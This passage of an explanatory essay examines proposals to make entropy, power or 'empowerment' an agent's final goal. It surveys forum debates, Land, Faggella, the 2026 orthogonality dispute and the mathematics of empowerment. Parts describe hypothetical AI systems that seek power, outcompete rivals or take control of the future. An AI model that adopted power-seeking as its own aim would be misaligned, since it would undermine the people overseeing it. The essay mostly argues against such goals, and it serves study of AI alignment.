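| Burn everything on day 1 in a bonfire | 100 MJ/K | 100 MJ/K | 1 |
| Use one tank a day | 50 MJ/K | 100 MJ/K | 243 |
| Keep all ten until the fuel decays | About 0 | 100 MJ/K | 59,049 |

An agent that wants as much entropy as possible by day 5 will choose the bonfire. One that cares only about final entropy has no preference, because all the energy ends up as heat, including the pump's once the water has run back down. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes the same point about fossil fuels, since burning them releases heat from ancient sunlight, which over a long enough time only evens out the balance. The bonfire seems wrong because it leaves nobody able to use the radio on day 6, and of the three scores, only the number of schedules reflects this.

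Saving the fuel also keeps the choice open, because people can still have a bonfire next week but cannot recover fuel they have already burned. Someone unsure whether entropy is worth producing therefore has a reason to wait, and this seems the best argument for preferring power to entropy as a goal. However, counting schedules also favours never using the fuel, and anyone who proposes options as a goal has to address that problem.

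Tyler notes that Dewar's mechanism is "totally blind to the future", whereas organisms store resources in fat, batteries and reservoirs against later shortages. But an agent that wanted entropy could be just as far-sighted as organisms are. On the forum, Tyler argued that blowing up a sun is usually a bad way to maximise entropy in the long term, because it tends to destroy living systems that would have produced more. At its most attractive, the entropy goal might lead an agent to protect life, gather resources and spread through space, and for a very long time that agent could look much like one that wanted power.

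However, an entropy maximiser that could reach a black hole would protect living things only until it had a way to throw them in. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so dropping even a small object into a large one adds an enormous amount. One of the island's tanks holds about 70 kilograms of diesel. Dropping that fuel into a black hole as heavy as the Sun would add about 10²⁶ joules per kelvin, or ten billion billion times what burning it would. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds that bacteria breeding on a supply of nutrients could never produce as much entropy as throwing the nutrients into any realistic stellar black hole.

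An agent that wants power treats entropy as an unwanted side effect of acting, and it burns fuel so that it can do more later. For an entropy maximiser, burning fuel serves the goal directly, and it saves fuel so that it can burn more later.

Tyler's terms obscure this difference. In another discussion, he listed "God's utility function" as a synonym for universal instrumental values, meaning aims such as control over space and resources that would serve almost any long-term goal. He therefore used the same name for having resources and for the entropy produced by using them.

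### Fifty children and a distant star

The forum argument began with Tyler's remark that our civilisation maximises entropy, which he thought hardly more interesting than maximising paperclips. A critic replied that people pursue art, friendship and fun on purpose, while entropy rises as a by-product of whatever they do. The critic then asked whether Tyler would torture fifty children to death if sadistic aliens offered in return to blow up a distant star, producing far more entropy than he ever could.

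Tyler answered that explosions usually reduce entropy production in the long run because they destroy living systems. The critic pointed out that this star was too far away to harm anyone, and another participant asked whether Tyler would then accept the trade. Tyler said that he had only described how ecosystems behave and that the "horrifying moral position" was the critic's misunderstanding. He added that the rest of the discussion did not seem worth his time. The critic did not believe Tyler would really torture anyone.

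Tyler's reply is fair as a defence of a description, because a claim about what rainforests do doesn't commit anyone to harming children. But Tyler had also called human values "a bunch of implementation details—not the real target", so it was reasonable to ask what he would give up for the real target.

The critic accused him of turning maximum entropy into a "fake utility function". The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Utility Functions*, about people who think they have found one simple goal that would make a superintelligence behave well. In his example, someone proposes complexity as the goal and promises that the machine will encourage mothers to love their daughters, because that relationship is complex. But a machine with that goal would look for something more complex. The person proposing it also evidently values love, since they recommend complexity because it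 leads to love. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters because it adds complexity.

The e/acc text by Jezos and bayeslord has this problem. They tell readers not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because these would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. Someone who cared only about converting free energy would not need that reassurance. Jezos and bayeslord evidently care about consciousness too, and hope that thermodynamics will lead to it.

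Power does no better on this test. Most people would refuse to torture fifty children for a large gain in power. Advocates make the same kind of argument when they promise that a power-seeking machine would keep humans around because they are useful. The fuel example favours power over entropy, but it does not show that only power matters.

### Kiefer's constrained entropy

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) makes a subtler case for entropy. He argues that living things maximise entropy under constraints, such as the structure of their bodies and what they know. Someone building a fire can steer the flames by arranging the kindling and logs, but the movement comes from the fire itself. In the same way, he thinks, constraints such as a reward function written in code cannot produce desire by themselves. He concludes that today's digital agents have no real motivation,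 and that a machine with values of its own would need hardware whose physical fluctuations are part of its thinking.

One of his examples is empowerment, which he breaks down into Shannon entropies:

*I*(*S*;*A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*),

where *S* is the resulting state and *A* the agent's action. In the random kitchen with its forty dishes, *H*(*S*) is log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, but knowing the order doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so *H*(*S*|*A*) is also 5.3 bits and the difference is zero. If the kitchen obeys and the diner orders each dish equally often, *H*(*S*|*A*) falls to zero and the difference is 5.3 bits. The subtraction separates control from chance. How much gas the cooks burn makes no difference to it, so an agent can maximise this quantity without trying to produce waste heat.

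Kiefer calls this openness to change "an ideal" as well as a descriptive principle. An agent that can do many things, understands what they mean and has no deep compulsion to do any particular one would have something like the detachment that Buddhists and Stoics admire. He links this ideal to the philosopher G. E. Moore's argument that a purely factual description always leaves open whether a situation is good. Entropy measures what a description leaves open, so Kiefer thinks it is well suited to be the source of value. But the entropy of a tray of coins measures uncertainty about which coins show heads, and someone who knew which side every coin showed could still ask whether the arrangement was good.

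He acknowledges that on his account even plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings, and that agreement on any specific value takes much more than a shared kind of motivation. He also accepts that, under conventional cosmology, the tendency he admires ends in thermodynamic equilibrium, where no agent could do anything. Until then, constraints give a living thing its particular form and values, and the goal of maximising entropy doesn't help decide which constraints are worth keeping.

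## Should something useful for almost any goal become a goal in itself?

Power is useful to agents with almost any goal. Since 2008, several writers have treated this as a reason to make power, or something close to it, a final goal.

### Four versions of the proposal

Roko Mijic, then a mathematics student at Cambridge, proposed *universal instrumental values* on his blog. Yudkowsky (2008), who argues against the idea in *Invisible Frameworks*, summarises it as the rule that people should adopt as final goals whatever a supermajority of agents would pursue as a means. Creativity was one of Mijic's examples. He compared his rule with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth and wisdom. Mijic thought his rule was more objective, apparently because another species might write a different list, whereas what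 most agents would find useful is a question of fact.

Richard Hollerith had been thinking about similar goals for longer. His *goal system zero* consists of two activities, which are the same whatever the "goal-implementing process" is for. One is to make the process more secure and robust, which would probably mean sending machines away from the Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light, and building the capacity for vast computations. The other is to refine the process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology.

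Nick Land starts from Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's central claim that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". According to Land, every final value in nature began as a means that grew out of proportion. He ranks intelligence highest, which improves all the other means.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, describes a "worthy successor" to humanity as a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to expand *potentia*, a term he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. He uses it to mean all the powers that keep living things going, from shells and claws to language and science. The successor's own power would therefore matter as part of the total it tries to increase.

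### The shared argument

These writers differ in many ways, but most of what they say fits an argument with three premises.

1. Agents with very different final goals all have reason to seek power.
2. Any more specific final goal, such as happiness or paperclips, is an accident of evolution, culture or training.
3. A goal that nearly every agent has reason to pursue deserves more allegiance than one that an agent holds by accident.
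4. So an agent that can choose its final goal should choose power.

Premise 1 is roughly the instrumental convergence thesis. Premise 2 is plausible for anyone who thinks minds have natural causes. Premise 3 contains the step from "useful" to "good" and needs its own defence. Land relies on it less than the others do, because he also predicts that agents optimising their own intelligence will outcompete the rest, so that no other final goal will last.

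### Power for whom?

Even premise 1 supports less than it seems to. A commenter named Carl pointed this out on Mijic's blog, in an exchange that a reader copied into the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. Mijic had written that if enough goals share the same means, a very large collection of agents will end up agreeing on what is right. Carl asked him to consider an agent X that wants as much suffering as possible and an agent Y that wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants agents like itself to gain capabilities, but would prefer less capability in the world as a whole if that served its own goal better.

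Mijic answered that his wording had been ambiguous. He had meant that a very large set of agents, "each considered in isolation", would arrive at the same notion of the right thing to do. This is true, but it no longer implies that the agents would agree with each other. Agents who want the same thing can still conflict, as Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V did when both wanted Milan.

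Readers worked out a small numerical version of the problem in *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, a later discussion of the post. There are two switches. Someone decides whether to flip switch A, and afterwards someone decides whether to flip switch B. Together the switches determine how much happiness the world contains:

| | B left alone | B flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A left alone | +1 | −1 |
| A flipped | +3 | −3 |

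Suppose the same agent controls both switches. If it wants happiness, it will leave B alone, so flipping A gets it +3 instead of +1. If it wants misery, it will flip B, so flipping A gets it −3 instead of −1. With either goal, the agent flips A, which is a way of gaining power here because it gives whoever controls B a larger effect on the outcome.

If the misery-lover controls A and the happiness-lover controls B, the misery-lover leaves A alone, because flipping it would give its opponent two extra units of happiness. The agents converge on flipping A only when each will use the result.

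The convergence thesis therefore gives an agent a reason to want power for itself or for agents that share its goals, but not to want power in general. This matters most for Faggella, whose goal is the total powers of life. A paperclip maximiser has a use for more paperclip maximisers, but an ocean full of intelligent octopuses is only an obstacle to it. Someone might still value all that life, as many people do, but they would need to justify it with something other than the claim that every agent wants power.

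There are also no actions that every possible mind would take. Yudkowsky imagines a green button and observes that, whatever it does, some possible mind has a utility function that forbids pressing it. He allows that a supermajority of possible minds might press a button offering free energy, but counting a supermajority requires deciding how much weight each kind of mind gets. For example, if minds like X and Y get equal weight, half will want the energy to go to X and half to Y. Yudkowsky sets this problem aside because he thinks the proposal has a worse one.

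### The question behind the answer

If the weighting is fixed and most agents do want power, everyone who does the count will get the same answer. Mijic found this answer a compelling reason to change his final goals. Yudkowsky did not, and he points out that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't either. It would see no reason to care about travel for its own sake if it were told that most agents find travel useful.

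Yudkowsky explains the difference with imaginary creatures called Pebblesorters, who care only about gathering pebbles into heaps of the right size, meaning a prime number of pebbles. When one of them proposes a heap of 91, another can settle the matter by saying "13 and 7!", since 13 × 7 = 91. The answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A human listener accepts the arithmetic but wonders why anybody should care whether a heap is prime. According to Yudkowsky, Mijic could see that question about pebbles but failed to ask of his own rule why anybody should care whether a goal is useful to most agents.

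The "framework" of the title is the set of values people already have, which they use to judge any change to their values, even if they don't notice. Mijic's standard was universality, and Yudkowsky thinks its appeal comes from a human instinct that a valid argument should persuade anyone. He accepts using human instincts to think about morality, but if the instinct for universality may count, so may the human concern for health, pleasure and truth. Once someone has defined health, the question of how much of it there is in a region also has one definite answer, so objectivity gives power no advantage over the items on Frankena's list.

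The objection is sound, but it applies equally to every value, so it weakens the case for power as a final goal no more than the case for happiness. It does remove the special authority that premise 3 was supposed to give power, which then has to be judged, like any other candidate, by what people find valuable in it when they think it over.

Mijic first replied that Yudkowsky was defining a moral theory as objectively right only if every possible computer program would agree with it. No theory would meet that definition, since one can write a program that always outputs "I disagree". Mijic rejected the definition and suggested calling his values "objectively canonical" instead of objectively right. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need the definition. He thinks humans can be correct about what is right even though Pebblesorters will never care. He was arguing only that Mijic's own preferred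 reason would also fail to move most minds.

After long thought, Mijic conceded that the criticism was largely correct. He wrote that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, and that one can in principle reject it. He still thought the exercise useful because it spelled out a common theme in transhumanist thought, which he called "techno-worship".

Another reader tried to repair the rule by making it refer to itself. Under the repaired rule, Q, an act is moral if most agents *who accept Q* consider it moral. Agents who accept Q therefore cannot simply agree to disagree. But the reader saw that a population in which most agents who accept Q approve of torture would be just as stable as one in which most of them condemn it.

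Mijic did not want to build a power-seeking machine. In the same 2008 discussion, he wrote that it would be "far too dangerous" to use any brand-new philosophical idea, including his own, for the goals of a seed AI, meaning a first AI that goes on to improve itself. He preferred to give such an AI the values people already have, for instance through coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought more carefully.

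### Driving with nowhere to go

Yudkowsky also objects that turning a means into a final goal would distort an agent's decisions. A person who wants chocolate has a reason to drive to the shop, and nearly every agent finds it useful to travel. Mijic's rule therefore seems to imply that people should value driving for its own sake and drive around without a destination. Yudkowsky calls this losing one's purpose and double-counting expected utilities.

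Suppose chocolate is worth 10 points, driving to the shop gives a 0.9 chance of getting it, and petrol and time subtract 4 points. The trip is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. If the driver now also values driving in itself at 9 points, the value it had as a means to chocolate, those points are counted twice and the same trip scores 14. A drive to a shop that has closed for the night scores 9 − 4 = 5, the same as the useful trip scored before.

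A defender of power as a final goal can fairly answer that driving is too narrow an example. An agent that valued power would stop driving once driving no longer added to what it could do. But an agent can make the same mistake with power itself. If it values the ability to get chocolate as well as the chocolate, it may refuse to spend its last petrol on the trip and so never eat any.

Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic had noticed only the attractive candidates. Mijic counted creativity as a universal instrumental value but not driving a car, and had written down no procedure for separating them. Marcello, a commenter, suggested a much harsher candidate, destroying all other agents whose goals might differ. Another reader objected that animals rarely wage war on their whole species, because it takes too many resources and they have better things to do. That explains animal behavior fairly well,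 but it is less reassuring about an agent that would need few resources to wage such a war.

One commenter drew a more modest lesson from the car example. Being able to drive increases both the good and the harm a person can do, so it is a good thing in someone who does more good than harm. On this view, power amplifies whatever its holder does, so its value depends on some other goal. This fits the ordinary opinion that car keys should go to a sober adult and not a drunk one, but the proposals were meant to do without such a goal.

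### Means that did become ends

Land's best evidence is that means have already become ends in every human being. Natural selection favoured a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and an attachment to children because children carried copies of their parents' genes. Yet people want these things for their own sake. A couple who use contraception still want sex, and parents who adopt love a child with none of their genes. If means became ends once, an agent that has a former means as its final goal can't be confused in principle.

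This history does answer anyone who thinks that a means could never become an end. However, it defends the goals that Land wants to dismiss equally well. If all final values began as means that grew out of proportion, then so did the love of music and the love of one's neighbour, and both are now real purposes that animals have. The fact that the pursuit of power came first and helped cause them is no reason to value power for its own sake.

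Calling such things "means" also confuses two senses of the word. Sugar helped genes to spread, which was never something the eater wanted. When people come to love what once only helped their genes, they haven't overruled an earlier goal of their own, but an agent that gave up human welfare for the sake of power would be overruling one.

Pollack accepts that Land's history may be true, but thinks it takes a leap of faith to claim also that looking for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success. He thinks a purpose above nature would have to come from God. He also considers the case in which Land's naturalism is right. If nature contains no purpose that binds everyone, he says, then people are free to choose their goals, and he would choose to promote the health, harmony and happiness of human societies. Land's premise leaves that choice open, because if nothing has authority over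 people's goals, then intelligence doesn't either.

### An agent with no goal of its own

A different defence, suggested by goal system zero, is that an agent with no other goal would have nothing else left to do. Someone might build a very capable agent and have no goal to give it, or the agent might decide on reflection that its goals were arbitrary. One participant in the 2008 discussion expected a conscious AI to reach that conclusion through something like meditation, and then to settle on a goal like Hollerith's.

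If an agent's utility function gives every outcome the same number, all its actions have the same expected utility. Strictly speaking, it then has no reason to do anything, including gather power, and launching spacecraft at near the speed of light is no better than lying still. If meditation can dissolve the wish to make paperclips, it is hard to see why the wish to do cosmology should survive.

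The defence works much better for an agent that thinks something may be worth pursuing but doesn't yet know what. In the two-switch example, suppose the agent gives equal odds to happiness being good or bad. If it will find out which before it reaches switch B, flipping A guarantees it a value of 3, by whichever standard turns out to be right, and leaving A alone guarantees only 1. So it should gain power first and inquire into values in the meantime. But if it will never find out, it has to set B without knowing which setting is better, and its expected value is zero whether or not it flipped A.

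That is a strong argument for gathering power under moral uncertainty, and it may be what attracts many people to these proposals. But in this argument, power is a means to whatever the agent discovers to be valuable. Such an agent has to keep asking what its power is for, and it should start using its power once it has a good enough answer. An agent with power as its final goal would not have this reason to ask the question or to stop gathering power.

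### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

In a 2025 essay, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell take a more hopeful view of the idea. They imagine a cook whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The cook doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But there is no cocoa, so the cook first has to get some, and getting it is a different kind of goal. A melted oven or smashed eggs would now be a serious problem, because the cook still needs them to bake the cake. Instrumental goals therefore come with unspoken limits, since someone who pursues one has reason not to wreck the other things the larger project requires.

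Wentworth and Lorell connect this to *corrigibility*, an AI's readiness to let people correct it. They suggest "dropping terminal goals altogether" and aiming for an agent that is corrigible toward the subgoals that many final goals share. It would treat all its goals somewhat as the cook treats the cocoa, taking care not to spoil whatever else people might be trying to do.

This reasoning counts against making universal means into ends, although it may at first look like another proposal to do so. The errand is safe because cocoa is only a means. If the cook wanted cocoa for its own sake, the eggs would no longer matter and the limits on the errand would vanish. Anyone persuaded by the cake example should be more reluctant to write power into a utility function.

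It is an open question whether the limits would hold without a final goal, such as baking a cake. Wentworth and Lorell hope that what most projects have in common can replace any particular project. Some shared subgoals, such as keeping the kitchen in working order, seem to benefit everyone who cooks there, but others don't. If two cooks each need six eggs for different cakes and the kitchen has only six, they have the same instrumental goal, but neither has a reason to leave eggs for the other. This is Carl's objection again, and it means that a designer would have to choose which shared subgoals to keep.

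### The 2026 dispute over orthogonality

In April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace published a new defence of Land's prediction, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. He grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. But he argues that we should not expect an agent that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay bound to a thin goal it picked up in training. When agents compete in rich environments, he argues, the goals with an advantage are those whose pursuit directly involves gaining intelligence, keeping options open and building better models of the world.

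One of lumpenspace's arguments is that a goal like making paperclips creates extra work for an agent. A paperclip is an everyday human concept, and each time the agent revises its physics, it has to work out what still counts as one. A chemist in 1770 who wanted above all to collect phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, would have faced this problem when the theory of phlogiston collapsed. lumpenspace thinks that in a close race, agents that have to keep reinterpreting their goals may lose to agents that seek power directly.

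Keeping a separate final goal probably does create extra work for an agent, but the amount could be very small. A paperclip maximiser can spend a million years acquiring resources and return to its definition of a paperclip only when it is time to build. An agent that valued open options for their own sake would have similar work to do. To count its options, it has to decide which outcomes are different, and a new theory of physics can change that as easily as it can change the meaning of "paperclip".

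His other main argument is that intelligence changes the goals it serves. He calls intelligence "adaptation to adaptation itself" because it helps in every niche, whereas a claw helps in only one. In humans, he writes, an urge to explore the next valley grew into mapping the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the wish for status produced rockets and abstract mathematics. This is good evidence that evolved goals can broaden in clever animals, but weaker evidence that they broaden towards power. Another of his examples is people who ruin their lives over chess, which is a new goal but a rather narrow one.

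Some critics replied that the essay disputes something the orthogonality thesis doesn't claim. They take even the strong form of the thesis to mean that someone who deeply understood intelligence could design a mind for almost any goal, with no more difficulty than the goal itself creates. One of them wrote that competition of course makes some goals more common than others, and that the thesis never denied this. lumpenspace answered that he was disputing the form of the thesis that arguments about catastrophe depend on. An earlier essay, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, criticizes the same ambiguity. It separates the claim that odd combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible from the much bolder claim that the two have almost no relationship, and argues that people overstate the chance of hostile AI by moving from the first claim to the second.

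Nothing lumpenspace says rules out the paperclip maximiser, but its possibility doesn't show which goals AI systems will end up with after training and competition. Only evidence about actual systems can show that. He lists several findings that would count against his view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through large changes in how they understood the world, or agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating agents that optimised for intelligence.

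A second group of critics doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. One mentioned ants, which flourish because they fit their surroundings so well. Software agents that copied themselves with almost no resources, mutated quickly and adopted each other's methods might overwhelm a few very clever rivals in the same way. lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Others argued that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that doesn't bring in enough energy to make up for it. A defender can answer that intelligence has so far brought in a great deal of energy by opening up new sources. That answer holds only while there are new sources to find. Once technology has matured, the fittest thing in the universe might be a swarm of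 simple probes with just enough intelligence to spread and gather energy.

The essay treats the possibility that one agent wins early as the strongest objection. An agent with a foolish goal might gain control of everything and then prevent any competitor from arising. lumpenspace answers that such a ruler would always have to repair itself, watch for threats and police its own descendants, all of which reward intelligence. In the discussion he added that Rome and the British Empire had each dominated a world without escaping selection. But an AI might be able to copy itself exactly, which no Roman or British ruler could do. And even if the ruler needed great intelligence to protect its paperclips, paperclips would still be its final goal.

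He also finds it contradictory that a mind reflective enough to conquer the world could fail to notice that its goal was an artefact of training. Critics replied that it would notice but not care. Most people who learn why they evolved to love their children go on loving them. This part of the essay's argument depends on something like premise 3, that an accidental origin counts against a goal, which its arguments about competition do not establish.

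Few of Land's admirers would welcome the swarm of simple probes, though it would be a fine outcome if winning were the standard of value. When lumpenspace explains what would be valuable about a future without humans, he mentions richer cognition, understanding and beauty, much as Frankena did.

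## Can options be measured as control over what an agent senses?

A designer who wants to give an agent power as its goal needs a way to measure power. Counting options goes wrong when many of them are the same, as on a menu that lists one soup forty times, and when choosing has no effect, as with a kitchen that ignores every order. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a 2005 paper by the University of Hertfordshire computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, proposed a measure called empowerment, which captures how much control an agent has over what it later senses. Empowerment avoids the second problem completely and the first some of the time.

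They were looking for a single utility function that would suit any species in any surroundings. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and a player of the board game Othello benefits from keeping many moves available. Their rule of thumb for an agent that doesn't know what to do was "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

### Mutual information and channel capacity

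The mathematics comes from communication theory, in which a sender transmits a signal and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits the receiver learns about the sent signal from the received one. For the obedient kitchen with forty dishes, it was 5.3 bits, provided that the diner ordered every dish equally often. If the diner orders soup every evening, the mutual information is zero, because the soup's arrival adds nothing to what was already known about the order, even though the diner could have had any of the forty dishes.

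*Channel capacity* corrects for such habits. It is the highest mutual information the sender could achieve with any way of choosing signals, so for the soup lover it is still 5.3 bits. Using every signal equally often isn't always best. Suppose a kitchen offers soup and fish, but half the time it has run out of fish and sends soup instead. A diner who orders each dish equally often achieves 0.31 bits. Ordering fish two times in five achieves 0.32, which is the capacity. For more complicated channels, the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best mixture of signals.

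To define empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's actions as the signal sent and its sensor reading as the signal received. The world in between is the channel. The agent takes *n* actions, starting at time *t*, and then reads its sensor:

*E* = max *I*(*A*ⁿ; *S*ₜ₊ₙ), over all probability distributions *p*(*a*ⁿ).

Here *A*ⁿ is the sequence of *n* actions, *S*ₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading at the end, *I* is the mutual information between them, and *p*(*a*ⁿ) is the probability of each possible sequence. The number of steps, *n*, is the horizon. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that if each sequence determines the final reading, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about, so each doubling of that number adds one bit.

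The maximum describes what the agent could do, and the agent doesn't have to follow the distribution that achieves it. To use empowerment as a goal, the agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could move to next and chooses the state with the most.

Suppose that in the world with two doors, the agent senses only which room it is in and must go through a door whenever there is one.

| Where the agent stands | Empowerment over one step | Empowerment over two steps |
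|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 bit (2 readings) | 2.32 bits (5 readings) |
| In the hall | 2 bits (4 readings) | 2 bits (4 readings) |
| In the closed room | 0 bits (1 reading) | 0 bits (1 reading) |

The figure of 2.32 bits is log₂ 5, because within two steps the agent can end up in the closed room or in any of the four end states beyond the hall. From the start, it will choose the hall, because the hall scores 2 bits and the closed room scores 0. Once in the hall, it would prefer not to go through any door, because every end state also scores 0.

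### A box on an empty grid

In the first experiment in the 2005 paper, an agent on an endless square grid can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. Its sensor reports its position. After *n* steps it can be in any of 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells, so its empowerment is log₂(2*n*² + 2*n* + 1) bits. That is 2.32 bits for one step (five cells) and 5.93 bits for five steps (61 cells). Empowerment is the same in every cell because the grid is identical in all directions from each one.

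Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the box won't move, it blocks some routes, and five-step empowerment near it falls as low as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises as the agent gets closer, up to 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of final agent and box positions.

This gain depends on the agent sensing the box's position as well as its own. An agent that senses only its own position moves the box as much as before but can't detect the change, so it has 5.93 bits everywhere, just as on the empty grid.

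The formula contains nothing specific to boxes, yet it makes a movable box attractive and a fixed one slightly unattractive, which is how most people would see them. In a second experiment, set in a ten-by-ten maze, the cells with high ten-step empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. The agent could therefore find central places by looking only ten steps ahead, even though centrality depends on the whole maze. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how general this result is, since one part of a world can be quite unlike another.

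### Why death scores zero

A footnote in the 2005 paper explains how to include a predator. Once the agent is dead, all its actions lead to the same outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid predators without any separate instruction to survive, provided the danger lies within its horizon.

Salge and colleagues go further and write that, from the empowerment perspective, vanishing empowerment is equivalent to death. For an agent with this goal, the closed room would be as bad as death, because the agent has nothing to choose in either case. Most prisoners would not consider confinement as bad as death. The measure also leaves out anything an agent can bring about after its own death. People write wills because they care who gets the house, but a will adds nothing to its author's empowerment, since the author will never sense the result.

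An agent can also lose all control while it is still running. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) studies a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent pushes the cart left or right ten times with a fixed force, then reads the pole's angle as one of 101 equal bins. When the pole starts at rest, empowerment drops abruptly to zero beyond a critical tilt, because the pole will fall whatever the agent does. A controller that always chose the push with the highest expected empowerment kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task.

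### How far ahead to look

The agent with the pole looks ten pushes ahead because someone chose that number. How far ahead an agent looks can change what it does even in the world with two doors. Suppose the agent may now stand still. If it looks one step ahead, the start scores 1.58 bits and the hall 2.32, so it goes to the hall. If it looks two steps ahead, the start scores 2.81 bits, because all seven places are within reach, while the hall still scores 2.32, so the agent stays at the start for ever.

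A short horizon can give very different places the same score. Salge and colleagues point out that, over one step, a small cell with walls one step away scores as high as an open field. On the grid, an agent that looks five steps ahead has no reason to approach a box seven cells away.

Looking further ahead doesn't always help. If the agent in the ten-by-ten maze can take 100 steps, it can reach any cell from any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they could be meaningfully involved in the world only by acting through limited mortals. They conclude that empowerment gives useful guidance only to agents with limited senses and abilities, but leave open how to choose the limits.

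The formula also assumes that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. Suppose a lift randomly swaps the functions of its two buttons after the agent has made its plan, then lights up a label showing which is which. An agent that presses a button without reading the label has no control over where it goes, so it has 0 bits of empowerment, while one that reads the label first has 1 bit. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) start from a later definition by Philippe Capdepuy that allows the agent to react to what it observes. They study *plasticity*, the extent to which an agent's observations shape its actions. They prove that all the information exchanged between an agent and its environment belongs either to the agent's empowerment or to its plasticity, and that the two can be in tension. Reading the label gives the agent in the lift more control,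 but an agent that maximised its control might have to become less responsive to what it observes.

### Eight tiles in the closed room

The closed room scores zero only because the agent's sensor reports nothing except which room it is in. Suppose this room's floor has eight tiles, the other floors are bare, and a better camera lets the agent sense which tile it is standing on. If it can step onto any tile in one move, the closed room offers eight different readings, or 3 bits, which beats the hall's 2. The agent now walks into a room it can never leave, even though only its camera has changed.

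The menu with one soup under forty names works the same way. If the diner senses only the taste, all forty orders produce the same sensation, so empowerment is zero, as it should be. If the diner can also read the name on the bill, empowerment is 5.3 bits.

A sensor that recorded the agent's own actions would be worse still. On the grid there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, and each would produce a different reading. The agent would then have 11.6 bits in every cell, even with a wall on every side. Salge and colleagues mention this case as another way to make all places look equally good.

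Empowerment can be infinite when a sensor reports a continuous quantity exactly, because a real number without noise can carry unlimited information. Rounding the readings makes empowerment finite, but can make it differ between positions that are otherwise alike. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line by 0.2 at a time, and its sensor rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent can produce two different readings, but at 1.0 only one. It therefore prefers 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

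One reply is that animals have this problem less, because natural selection has already fitted their senses to differences that matter for survival. An animal that sought control over what it sensed would therefore seldom waste time on tiles. This is a reasonable defence of empowerment as a theory of animal behaviour, but it is less helpful to someone who has to choose a machine's sensors.

The designer could also choose the sensors by maximising empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues tried this with an agent on a grid that had a signal source at its centre. They used artificial evolution to find the arrangement of detectors that gave the agent the most empowerment, with a small penalty for each detector. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best detectors formed a cluster that roughly located the source. From 12 cells onwards, they formed an arc that gave only its direction. The sensors had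 adapted to what the agent's movements could change from each place. But the agent's movements can also change the tiles in the closed room, so this method would favour a camera that could see them.

### Differences that don't matter

Even with well-chosen sensors, empowerment gives the same weight to every difference the agent can sense and control. If the agent's sensor registers a fatal fall, a cell at the edge of a cliff has the same one-step empowerment as a cell on open ground, because the fall replaces one of the five outcomes. The agent won't step over the edge, since it would have no empowerment afterwards, but the measure still counts falling as an option like any other. Yet people often prefer one good option to several bad ones. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) notes that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary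 negotiation than many poor ones.

*What Is Worth Representing* (2026) addresses the problem in a different setting, where an agent edits its own model of the world and empowerment measures its control over what that model becomes. The exact formula counts two versions of the model as different even when they would lead to the same behaviour. The paper proposes comparing models by which goals they allow the agent to achieve. This removes the duplicates, but it requires someone to supply a set of goals, and empowerment was originally attractive because it didn't need any.

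*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) offers a way to avoid choosing goals. It argues that an agent trained to maximise empowerment learns to represent only the aspects of the world that it can control. This helps because the agent could learn to ignore many irrelevant details, such as the weather. But an agent can also control many things that nobody has any reason to care about. It would still notice the tiles and the name on the bill, because both depend on what it does.

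### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the action sequences get longer. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that the number of sequences of *n* actions is the number of available actions raised to the power *n*, and that each state needs its own optimisation, which cannot reuse the results for neighbouring states. On the grid there are 3,125 sequences of five actions, nearly 10 million of ten, and about 95 trillion of twenty.

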